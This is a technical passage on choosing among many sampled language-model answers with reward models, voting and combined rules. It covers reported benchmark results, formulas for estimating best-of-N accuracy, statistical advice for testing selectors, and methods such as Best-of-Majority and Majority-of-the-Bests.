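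OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 74% with one sample per problem on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Taking a majority vote over 64 samples raised accuracy to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

The last two figures differ in both the selector and the number of samples, so the 10-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of the scorer alone. OpenAI did not report a vote over 1,000 samples, though it might not have done much better than the vote over 64, since accuracy from voting tends to level off early. The gap amounts to only about 3 of the 30 problems in the two exams.

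OpenAI also did not report coverage, which would have been hard to interpret because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. OpenAI did not say how it trained the scoring function, how large the function was, or whether the function took agreement among the samples into account. The result shows that selection from 1,000 candidates can work well on hard mathematics, but others can't learn from it how to build such a selector or how rare the correct solutions were on the extra problems.

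The same announcement reports how a version of o1 with further training in programming performed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose 50 using public tests, tests written by a model and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362. Selection gained 57 of the 206 points between random submission and the larger limit. How much of that gain came from the learned scorer is unknown, and the tests may account for most of it.

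Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reports similar experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude scored 84.8% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 independent samples. Accuracy with the scoring model kept improving with more samples after majority vote had levelled off. Anthropic plotted both methods over a range of sample counts, which makes this a better comparison than OpenAI's, but it didn't describe the scoring model either.

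*Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic also used 256 responses and a learned scorer for its higher AIME result. R&D World gives the two AIME 2024 scores as 61.3% and 80.0%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Anthropic discarded the programs that failed visible tests, then ranked the rest with a learned scorer, so the score depends on both, as OpenAI's programming result does.

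Independent measurements suggest how much room for improvement remained on GPQA. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, reports five runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on each of the 198 questions in the GPQA Diamond subset. The model averaged 76.8% per run, and oracle selection from the five answers would have reached 90.9%. Anthropic reported 84.8% using the computation of 256 samples, although the settings differed. Guessing among four options inflates the oracle score, so some of the gap reflects lucky guesses that no scorer could be expected to identify.

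On other tasks, the generator was the main limit. Balachandran and colleagues also tested 3SAT, in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. GPT-4o averaged 13.0%, and perfect ("oracle") selection from five attempts raised this only to 35.1%. Even with such selection, the gains from extra sampling shrank on the most complex problems.

### Hard benchmarks in 2026

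*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on a difficult benchmark. It used seven language models to judge 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. The method combines the judges' scores and estimates how reliable each judge is without labelled answers.

To compare selectors, the researchers kept only the 649 text questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, so coverage on this set is 100%.

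| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 52.1% |
| Average of all seven judges | 51.4% |
| Best single judge, chosen with the answer key | 53.5% |
| FUSE | 54.3% |

The best method answered about 14 more questions correctly than random choice, a gain of 2.2 points out of a possible 47.9. It still failed on 46% of the questions, all of which had a correct answer in the pool. The judges included GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, so the difficulty isn't confined to small reward models. However, the average solve rate was 52%, so correct answers were often common. The results aren't broken down by solve rate, so they don't show how the judges did on questions with the fewest correct answers.

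The same researchers got a much larger gain on 123 modified problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking generated the answers, and nine open models judged them. A randomly chosen answer was right 53.3% of the time, almost the same as on Humanity's Last Exam. Majority vote reached 57.7%, and both FUSE and a simple average of the judges reached 63.8%.

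The average solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how much selection will help. One likely reason for the difference is how often the judges made the same mistakes. On the olympiad problems, most judges were only slightly better than chance, but their errors were nearly independent, so averaging cancelled many of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the stronger judges tended to be wrong about the same answers. Iyengar found a similar pattern on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. When correct solutions are very rare, a few wrong answers that fool every judge are enough to outrank them.

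Selection did better on *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require long searches for information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of the questions correctly with one sample, and coverage reached 38.3% with 16. Choosing the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence gave 24.6%, better than a plain or weighted majority vote. This gained about half of the available improvement without a separate reward model. Most of the remaining errors were generation failures, since none of the 16 answers was correct on 62% of the questions. Selection failures accounted for about 14% of the questions. A better generator or more samples could therefore help more here than a better selector.

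In research mathematics, the candidates can be proof sketches or constructions, with no final answer to vote on. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which studies how to rank candidate solutions to research-level problems without an answer key, leaves out majority vote for this reason. Without a vote, the selector has to identify a rare correct solution from its content alone.

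## Testing a selector before relying on it

How well a selector works depends on the problems, the generator and the number of candidates, so published results can only suggest which selectors are worth trying. Users should test a selector on their own kind of problem, with candidates from their own generator, before relying on it.

### Collecting problems and candidates

The test problems should have known answers, resemble the intended use in subject, difficulty and length, and be absent from the reward model's training data. A few hundred is a sensible minimum, because small tests are very noisy. Half of the problems should be for choosing the reward model, the rule for combining step scores and the number of candidates (N), and the other half for a single final measurement.

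For each problem, the tester should draw more candidates than the planned N, ideally at least four times as many, using the same generator and temperature planned for actual use. The tester should record each candidate's score, its final answer and whether that answer is right.

Then group the problems by solve rate, because an average over all of them can hide a selector that fails on the hard ones.

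The draws used to group problems by solve rate should be separate from the draws used to test the selector. A problem with a solve rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no correct candidate in 64 draws. If it is labelled "never solved" on that basis and the selector is tested on the same draws, every selector will score zero on it because there is no correct candidate to choose.

### Estimating accuracy at every N from one pool

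As with choosing N, you can estimate accuracy by drawing repeatedly at random from a larger scored pool. The WebGPT paper (Nakano et al.) gives a formula for the exact average over all possible draws, which makes repeated drawing unnecessary.

Sort the M candidates for a problem by score, lowest first. Let c_i be 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The estimated accuracy of best-of-n is

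sum over i from n to M of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)] × c_i,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(M, n) possible sets of n candidates. The candidate at rank i wins a set if it is in the set and the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) sets.

The table applies the formula to an invented pool of five candidates, two of which are correct. The columns for n give each candidate's share of the wins.

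| Rank | Score | Correct | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.61 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | No | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Best-of-n accuracy** | | | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| **Oracle accuracy** | | | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

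For example, for n = 3 there are C(5, 3) = 10 sets. The candidate at rank 4 wins C(3, 2) = 3 of them and the one at rank 3 wins C(2, 2) = 1, so accuracy is 4/10.

The estimate is unbiased (right on average) because any n of the M candidates are equivalent to n fresh draws, but it becomes noisy as n approaches M. The top candidate is selected in a fraction n/M of the sets, so at n = M the estimate depends entirely on that candidate. If M is four times the planned N, the top candidate is selected in only a quarter of the sets of size N.

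If the candidates at ranks 4 and 5 had the same score, the estimate for n = 3 would be 40% or 70%, depending on which one the sorting program put last. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights within each group of tied candidates, which gives 55%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) counts the sets whose winner comes from the tied group. There are C(E, n) − C(L, n) of them, where E is the number of candidates that score no higher than the group and L is the number that score strictly lower.

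Ties can be very common with judges that give only a few different scores. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on altered grade-school problems. The judge scored each solution separately, and the share of pools with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93% as the pools grew from 2 to 8 candidates.

When a task has no answer key, the winner may have to be evaluated with the judge's scores, but the score that selected it is not a fair measure of its quality. If a judge's scores vary between runs, the winner is often a candidate that got a lucky score. The top score therefore rises with the number of candidates, even if they are all equally good. Shah and Li score each candidate several times, select with some of the scores and evaluate the winner with the rest. With three scores per candidate, they use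 two to select and one to evaluate, then rotate the roles. This removes the bias from lucky scores, but not any consistent error in the judge.

Nakano and colleagues evaluated the selected candidates with another reward model, trained on separate data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to overestimate quality at much larger n.

### Comparing the curves

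To test a selector, it helps to plot accuracy against N for each group of problems, with separate lines for one sample, majority vote, best-of-N and oracle selection. The one-sample line is flat, at the average share of correct candidates. If k of a problem's M candidates are correct, oracle accuracy at N is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N). Majority vote depends on the candidates' answers rather than their ranking, so estimating its accuracy requires repeated random draws of N candidates. A simple rule, such as returning the shortest solution, is worth adding to the plot because Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a case where a simple rule beat a weak judge.

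The recovered share measures how much of the possible gain the selector achieves:

recovered share = (best-of-N − one sample) / (oracle − one sample).

It is 1 for a perfect selector, 0 for one that does as well as a random choice, and negative for one that does worse. In the pool of five, it is 1/3 at n = 2, 0 at n = 3, and −1/3 at n = 4.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues used this measure on SWE-bench Verified, with eight candidate fixes per task from GPT-5.4 nano. One sample solved 67.0% of the 500 tasks, their selector 76.4% and oracle selection 79.0%, so the selector recovered 9.4 of the possible 12.0 points, or 78.3%. A perfect selector would have solved only 13 of the 118 tasks that theirs missed, because the pool had no correct fix for the rest. Doubling the pool to 16 raised oracle accuracy by only 0.2 points, or one task, so further progress would need a better generator.

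With candidates from another generator, Qwen3.6-27B, oracle accuracy was almost the same, at 79.2%, but the recovered share was only 24%. Giving the judge access to the code repository raised the recovered share to 40% with the same candidates, which still leaves room for a better selector to make a large difference.

The recovered share is unreliable when the oracle gain is small. If one sample scores 95% and the oracle 96% on 100 problems, a single problem moves the share from 0% to 100%. The one-sample accuracy should be averaged over the same pool. The 67.0% above came from a separate run, and if the true figure were 65%, the recovered share would be 81%. The share can also fall while the selector's accuracy rises, because oracle accuracy often rises faster.

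The shape of the curve gives some evidence about which kind of error the checker makes. Accepting some wrong solutions caps accuracy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* points out that rejecting correct solutions only slows the rise, although this holds only if the checker accepts no wrong ones. If the solve rate is 10% and such a checker accepts half of the correct solutions, accuracy still reaches about 96% at N = 64.

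A final check is to count how many answers change from right to wrong as N grows. With each problem's candidates in a random order, the selector picks from the first 16, then from the first 64. Because the larger pool contains the smaller one, the selected answer can change only if a new candidate scores higher. If accuracy on 500 problems rises from 60% to 62%, the net gain of 10 problems could come from 12 gains and 2 losses, or from 60 gains and 50 losses. In the second case, the scorer is overrating many wrong solutions, which the net gain hides. Reading the newly selected solutions may reveal a shared feature, such as an unusual format or an answer that few other candidates reached.

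### Why a leaderboard score is not enough

Public benchmarks for reward models take much less work than this procedure, but their results can be misleading. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared AceMath and other reward models on two benchmarks that use problems from MATH-500. The reward model has to pick the correct solution over one wrong solution in the mathematics split of RewardBench, and over nine wrong solutions in RewardMATH.

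| Reward model | RewardBench, MATH-500 | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 95.1% | 34.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

Several models that scored about 95% or more on RewardBench scored only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH. RewardMATH's larger number of wrong solutions per problem explains only a small part of the drop. If ArmoRM beat each of nine similar wrong solutions 98.7% of the time, it would beat all nine at least 88% of the time.

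The style of the solutions probably matters more. In RewardBench, humans wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. In best-of-N, the same generator writes every candidate, so the reward model can't rely on this difference.

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured best-of-8 accuracy, or how often the solution a reward model picks from eight candidates is correct, on seven mathematics benchmarks. General reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench averaged 61% to 63%, below the 65% achieved by majority vote. But the candidate pools mixed solutions from eight generators, so a reward model could improve its accuracy by recognising which solutions came from stronger generators. Testing with a single generator would rule that out.

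Newer benchmarks are better guides to how well a reward model will select answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished questions from real users, with four answers to choose from in most categories. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and the new scores correlated strongly with best-of-N performance.

A good correlation helps in choosing which models to test, but the model with the best overall score can still be the wrong choice for a particular task. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest average in those results, 84.1%, but scored 77.6% in mathematics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% and scored 89.8% in mathematics. Choosing among four answers also gives little evidence about the extreme scores that determine which answer is selected from hundreds. Yano and colleagues took all six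 of their reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, yet the accuracy of one of them, RAMO, fell particularly often as the number of candidates grew.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Best-of-N accuracy gives a process reward model no credit for rejecting faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. To see how common such reasoning is, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team checked by hand a sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions that had reached the right answer. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

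On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, every openly available process model tested from developers other than the Qwen team found the error less than half the time on average. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B averaged 13.9%. The Qwen team's own models averaged 53.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 58.1% for the 72-billion one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found that some process models behave much like outcome models. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely determines both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so the final answer often decided the ranking. They attribute this to developers optimising process models for best-of-N accuracy.

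If people will rely on the reasoning, or the same scorer will later rank proofs, the test should also include a benchmark for finding wrong steps and a human check of the reasoning in some selected solutions with right answers, especially on hard problems.

### How many problems the test needs

If a selector is right on a share a of n test problems, the standard error of that share is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

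With 30 problems and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 problems and 2.2 with 500. The 2024 AIME tests that many papers use have 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the random seed moved a model's accuracy by 5 to 15 points, with particularly large variation on AIME.

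Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates evaluation noise into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the model's different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. A large pool of candidates reduces only the prediction noise. If a selector always succeeds on half of all problems and always fails on the rest, a test with 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even with 10,000 candidates per problem. Error bars should therefore be calculated from the spread of results across problems, with each problem counted once.

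Comparing two selectors on the same problems removes much of the noise, because both tend to do well on the easy ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference on each question and reporting the standard error of those differences. Suppose best-of-N and majority vote each score around 65% on 500 problems. Only best-of-N is right on 40 of them and only the vote is right on 25, so best-of-N leads by 3 points. The standard error of that lead is 3.0 points if we treat the results as separate tests, but 1.6 if we compare them problem by problem. Even with the smaller standard error, the lead falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

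Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, separate tests can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A small test is unreliable even when its problems are very hard. Solving one famous open problem would be impressive, but Wang points out that the usual statistics apply once a model solves some of the problems in a test.

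Picking the top scorer among many selectors on a small test also overstates the winner's accuracy. If ten equally good selectors had independent results on 30 problems, the top scorer would appear about 14 percentage points better than it is. The real effect is usually smaller because selectors choosing from the same candidate pools have correlated results, but this bias is the reason for keeping half of the problems for the final measurement.

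### Common symptoms and their likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Oracle accuracy is low and barely rises with N | The generator almost never solves the remaining problems |
| Oracle accuracy rises but best-of-N stays flat | The scorer cannot pick out the rare correct solutions, or improves too slowly to notice |
| Best-of-N matches one sample at every N | The scores carry little information, or most candidates tie |
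| Best-of-N rises, then falls | A few wrong solutions get extremely high scores |
| Best-of-N falls from N = 2 onwards | Wrong solutions usually outscore correct ones |
| Best-of-N falls, then recovers | Correct solutions score lower on average but have more of the highest scores |
| Accuracy drops only in one subject, with one generator or on long solutions | Those problems or solutions are unlike the reward model's training data |
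| The leaderboard score is high but the recovered share is low | The benchmark rewards something other than correctness, such as style, or its candidates are too easy to tell apart |
| Selected answers are right but the reasoning is faulty | The scorer judges mainly the final answer |
| The best selector changes when the test problems change | The test has too few problems |

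## Combining reward scores with agreement among candidates

When best-of-N accuracy rises and then falls as N grows, the selector is usually picking a few overrated wrong solutions from the large pools. Best-of-N ignores how many candidates reached each answer, and several rules combine that count with the reward scores. Most of these rules reuse candidates that the selector has already scored, so trying them takes almost no extra compute.

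### Why agreement can expose an overrated answer

Li and colleagues found on MATH-500 that the highest-scoring wrong solution usually has an answer that few other candidates share. Suppose a pool has 50 wrong candidates whose answers fall evenly on 20 values, and the reward model greatly overrates a random 2% of wrong solutions. The chance that it overrates at least one of the 50 is 64%, and one is enough to make best-of-N choose a wrong answer. The chance that it overrates at least two with the same answer is only about 2%. A rule that requires high scores from more than one candidate with the same answer would therefore avoid most of these mistakes.

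Combining reward scores with agreement works only if the overrated solutions make unrelated mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the chance that two of them share an answer rises from 2% to 26%, and their agreement makes the mistake look more credible.

The rules are easiest to compare on one small pool. The ten candidates below have invented scores.

| Answer | Candidates | Scores | Total | Average |
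|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.40 | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| B | 3 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Best-of-N returns C and majority vote returns A. Answer B is second in both reward score and number of votes, and all three candidates that reached it scored fairly high. If the pool is typical of problems the generator can solve, B is a good choice.

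### Weighting each vote by its score

The score-weighted vote did best in Sun and colleagues' tests on harder problems. It chooses the answer whose candidates have the highest total score, then returns the highest-scoring solution with that answer. In the pool of ten, it chooses B, which has a total of 2.25. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) proposed this vote for problems on which most candidates are wrong but a minority are well reasoned. Its scores were estimated probabilities of being correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used the same vote with 96 samples per problem.

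Unlike best-of-N, the rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Adding 1 to every score gives A a total of 6.65 and B 5.25, so A wins. Subtracting 1 instead makes every score negative, and C wins with −0.05 because it has only one negative score to add. Neither change affects the ranking of the candidates. Preference models are especially prone to this problem because their training leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary.

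In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) summed the raw scores of GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, this score-weighted vote reached only 36.4%, against 75.8% for majority vote and 78.1% for best-of-N. They don't explain the result, but negative scores may be the cause, because each additional candidate that gave an answer would then lower that answer's total.

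Labelled candidates can be used to calibrate reward scores. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) derives the best way to combine the two signals, a weighted vote whose weights depend on the generator and the reward model. The learned weights were strongly negative for low-scoring candidates, so these candidates counted against their answers. In an ordinary sum of positive scores, even a terrible solution adds a little to its answer's total. The calibrated vote was more accurate than baselines such as best-of-N while using roughly 20% to 40% of the computation.

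Log-odds give a simple example of the effect of negative weights. If each score s is a probability, its weight is log(s/(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below 0.5. The totals in the pool of ten become −3.6 for A, 3.3 for B and 2.9 for C. B still wins narrowly, but C would win if its score were 0.97 instead of 0.95. Very high scores strongly influence the totals, so the reward model's extreme scores need to be reliable.

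Another way to adjust the weights is to compare candidates in pairs. *Compare to Correct* (2026) does this and improves votes weighted by a process reward model in most settings. With candidates from InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 39.8%.

### Letting only the top scorers vote

Cobbe and colleagues had a simpler remedy for the decline they saw in large pools. They ranked the candidates by score, kept the top k and took an unweighted majority vote among those. The best k was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200, so the best share to keep fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

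In the pool of ten, any k from 3 to 6 returns B. With k = 1 the rule is best-of-N, and when k is 8 or more, the five A candidates have enough votes to win. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the answer. But k needs tuning on labelled problems for each pool size.

### Dropping rare answers before using the scores

Best-of-Majority, from Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, uses agreement as a filter:

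1. Group the candidates by final answer and work out each answer's share of the pool.
2. Drop every answer whose share is below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest score. In the experiments, an answer's score was the average over its candidates.

With a threshold of 20%, C and D drop out of the pool of ten, and B beats A by 0.75 to 0.33.

The rule comes with a guarantee, which relies on the fact that a small average error limits the reward model's error on common answers but barely limits it on rare ones. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's answers to this problem, with scores and true quality both between 0 and 1. An answer that the generator gives with probability a contributes a × (its error)² to that mean, so its error cannot exceed √(ε²/a). If ε² = 0.001, the score of an answer that the generator gives 10% of the time can be off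 by at most 0.1, but the score of one it gives 0.1% of the time can be off by 1, the whole range of the scale.

Let p be the probability of the correct answer and δ the reward model's error on it. If the threshold is 3p/4 and N is at least

(16/p) × log(1/(pε²)),

the probability of returning a wrong answer is at most

δ + a constant × √(ε²/p).

Di and colleagues prove this for a more general setting in which the selector may submit k answers, where the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They also prove that no selector's worst-case guarantee can be better by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N's worst-case error, by contrast, grows roughly as √(Nε²), so for a fixed reward model, a larger pool allows a worse result.

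The guarantee applies when exactly one answer is correct, the average error is small on the given problem, and the threshold suits the solve rate. Nobody knows the solve rate of a new problem, and the average error may be large on an unfamiliar one.

The guarantee is also weak where correct answers are rare. With p = 0.2 and ε² = 0.001, the threshold is 15% and N must be at least about 680. With the constant from the proof, the second term is about 0.14 once N is well above that minimum. With p = 0.001 and the same reward model, N must be at least about 220,000 and the second term is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because a probability can never exceed 1.

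The experiments used two small Qwen models as generators and the 7-billion-parameter AceMath reward model. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, Best-of-Majority beat majority vote and best-of-N for every number of submissions from 1 to 10. On the 2024 AIME, Di and colleagues varied the number of samples per problem, N, from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N tended to worsen as N grew, while Best-of-Majority led from N = 200 upwards and did not fall much.

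The filter in the AIME test was very mild. In pools of more than 100 candidates, its threshold was 0.5%, so an answer needed only 2 candidates out of 200, or 11 out of 2,000. Removing answers with almost no support was evidently enough to prevent most of the decline. However, the AIME has only 30 problems, and the best-of-N baseline ranked answers by their average score instead of taking the highest-scoring solution. Averaging lowers the scores of common answers more than those of answers with one candidate, so this baseline may have been more vulnerable to rare answers than ordinary best-of-N.

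### Taking the most frequent winner

Best-of-N can pick different answers from different pools of candidates for the same problem. In an example from Rakhsha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B solved a mathematics question 30% of the time with one sample. Best-of-N raised this considerably but never reached 80%, however large the pool. On about 175 of 500 such questions, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. If the correct answer to one of these questions is the one best-of-64 is most likely to pick, a selector that could identify the most likely pick would always get that question right.

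Majority-of-the-Bests estimates that winner from a single pool:

1. Choose a number m smaller than N.
2. Draw m candidates at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and record the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times and return the answer that won most often.

Step 3 doesn't need any actual drawing. With the candidates in order from lowest score to highest, the one at rank k wins with probability

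(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m.

For m = 3 in the pool of ten, C wins unless none of the three draws is C, so its probability is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. B wins if the draws include a B but no C, which has probability 0.9³ − 0.6³, or 51%. A wins the remaining 22% of the time, so the rule returns B.

The value of m must be well below N. If m = N, the top candidate appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins each of those, so the result is always the same as best-of-N. In the pool of ten, B wins for m from 2 to 6 and C from 7 upwards. A simple choice is the square root of N, rounded down. Rakhsha and colleagues also tried an adaptive method, which picks the m at which the winning probabilities change least when m shrinks by a quarter. Both methods came close to the best accuracy possible with any m.

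They tested five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models, with 128 candidates per question. They report consistent improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations, but their detailed results for the adaptive version show 23 gains, 2 ties and 5 losses. The gains reached 11 points, while the losses were all under 1 point and occurred on grade-school mathematics or CommonsenseQA. The table gives accuracy for the generator Qwen2.5-3B with the GRM reward model.

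| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, Majority-of-the-Bests had a smaller advantage over score-weighted voting. It still beat best-of-N in 14 of 15 combinations, but it lost to the weighted vote in 5, by up to 3.5 points. The best combined rule therefore depends on the reward model. However, Majority-of-the-Bests uses only the order of the scores, so it can't collapse as the weighted vote did.

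Rakhsha and colleagues also worked out a case in which a question has two possible answers. Each candidate's score is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error that is never negative and averages 1. With an unlimited pool, Majority-of-the-Bests always picks the answer that best-of-N is more likely to pick. At a solve rate of 30%, best-of-N is right 54% of the time, so Majority-of-the-Bests is always right, while majority vote is always wrong. At a solve rate of 20%, best-of-N is right 40% of the time, and both other rules always fail.

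### Using agreement to decide what to generate

Agreement can also guide generation while the pool is still growing. Li and colleagues built such a method, Optimal Clustering Tree Search, around their finding about rare wrong answers. It works as follows:

1. Generate a set of full solutions. If they contain only a few different answers, treat the problem as easy, stop, and return the best-scored solution for the most common answer.
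2. Otherwise, group the solutions by answer, add up the scores in each group, and take the best solution from each of the top few groups.
3. Keep the opening steps of those solutions, generate new endings for them, and return to step 2, keeping more steps each time.
4. After the last round, return the solution with the highest score.

If the method keeps two groups from the pool of ten, it continues from the B solution that scored 0.80 and the A solution that scored 0.40. It drops C, even though C has the highest score in the pool.

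With Qwen2.5-3B and a process reward model, this method reached 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 61.2% for best-of-N and 64.2% for majority vote. Most of that gain probably comes from generating new endings, because beam search with the same reward model reached 72.6% without grouping any answers. The score-weighted vote reached only 59.8% with this reward model, so weighting votes by poor scores can be less accurate than ignoring the scores.

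Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, use agreement to choose among several generators. Each of four models offers one candidate at a time, and the method admits one of the four to the pool. It picks the candidate that gives the enlarged pool the highest value of

sum over candidates i of w_i × [α × r_i + (1 − α) × agreement_i].

Here r_i is the candidate's score, agreement_i is the share of the pool with the same answer, and the weights w_i are proportional to e^(β × r_i) and add up to 1. The experiments used α = 0.4 and β = 100,000. With β that large, almost all the weight falls on the top scorer, so the formula reduces to 0.4 times the top score plus 0.6 times the share of the pool with the top scorer's answer.

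Suppose the pool already contains the three B candidates and the A candidate that scored 0.40. Admitting C would give 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.50. Admitting another A would give 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.68, so the method would admit a low-scoring A over C. But the final choice is ordinary best-of-N over the admitted candidates, so if C arrives when the pool is empty, it is admitted and eventually chosen. With a single generator there is nothing to choose between, and the method is the same as best-of-N.

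With 256 samples, accuracy averaged 58.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 56.2% to 56.4% for best-of-N with each model alone. The largest gain over the baselines was 3.4 points. The result needs repeating, because the margins of error were about 1 point and, oddly, a mathematics model and an older programming model scored almost the same on their own. Geuter and Kornhardt also tried ranking each new candidate by α × r + (1 − α) × agreement, which seems more natural, but found that it did not work well.

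### When the lone answer is correct

On a very hard problem, the correct answer may be C, which the generator produces only once in ten tries. If the reward model gives C the highest score, best-of-N selects the correct answer, while majority vote and the combined rules select a wrong one.

| Rule | Settings that return B | Settings that return C |
|---|---|---|
| Score-weighted vote | The scores as they are | Each score raised to the fifth power or higher |
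| Vote among the top k | k from 3 to 6 | k = 1 |
| Best-of-Majority | At least 2 or 3 supporters required | No minimum |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | m from 2 to 6 | m of 7 or more |

Every setting that returns C reduces the influence of agreement until the rule behaves like best-of-N. No setting returns the right answer in both the case where B is right and the case where C is right, because the pool looks the same in both. Only a better scorer or evidence from similar problems can distinguish the two cases.

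Larger pools don't remove the difficulty. With 128 candidates and m = 11, a lone correct candidate with the highest score wins only 8% of the draws in Majority-of-the-Bests, so some other answer will almost always win more. When Rakhsha and colleagues sorted questions by solve rate and by the accuracy of the reward model, choosing from m candidates instead of N hurt most where the reward model was accurate and the generator weak. These are the very hard problems where best-of-N can help most.

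### Where voting converges on a wrong answer

Majority vote relies only on agreement among candidates, and its limits apply in part to every rule that combines agreement with reward scores. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the pool grows, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems where the most common answer is correct, however many samples are drawn.

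Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 30% and one particular wrong answer with probability 40%, with the remaining 30% scattered among other answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote over 100 samples about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 almost never. Meanwhile, coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, rises to practically 100%.

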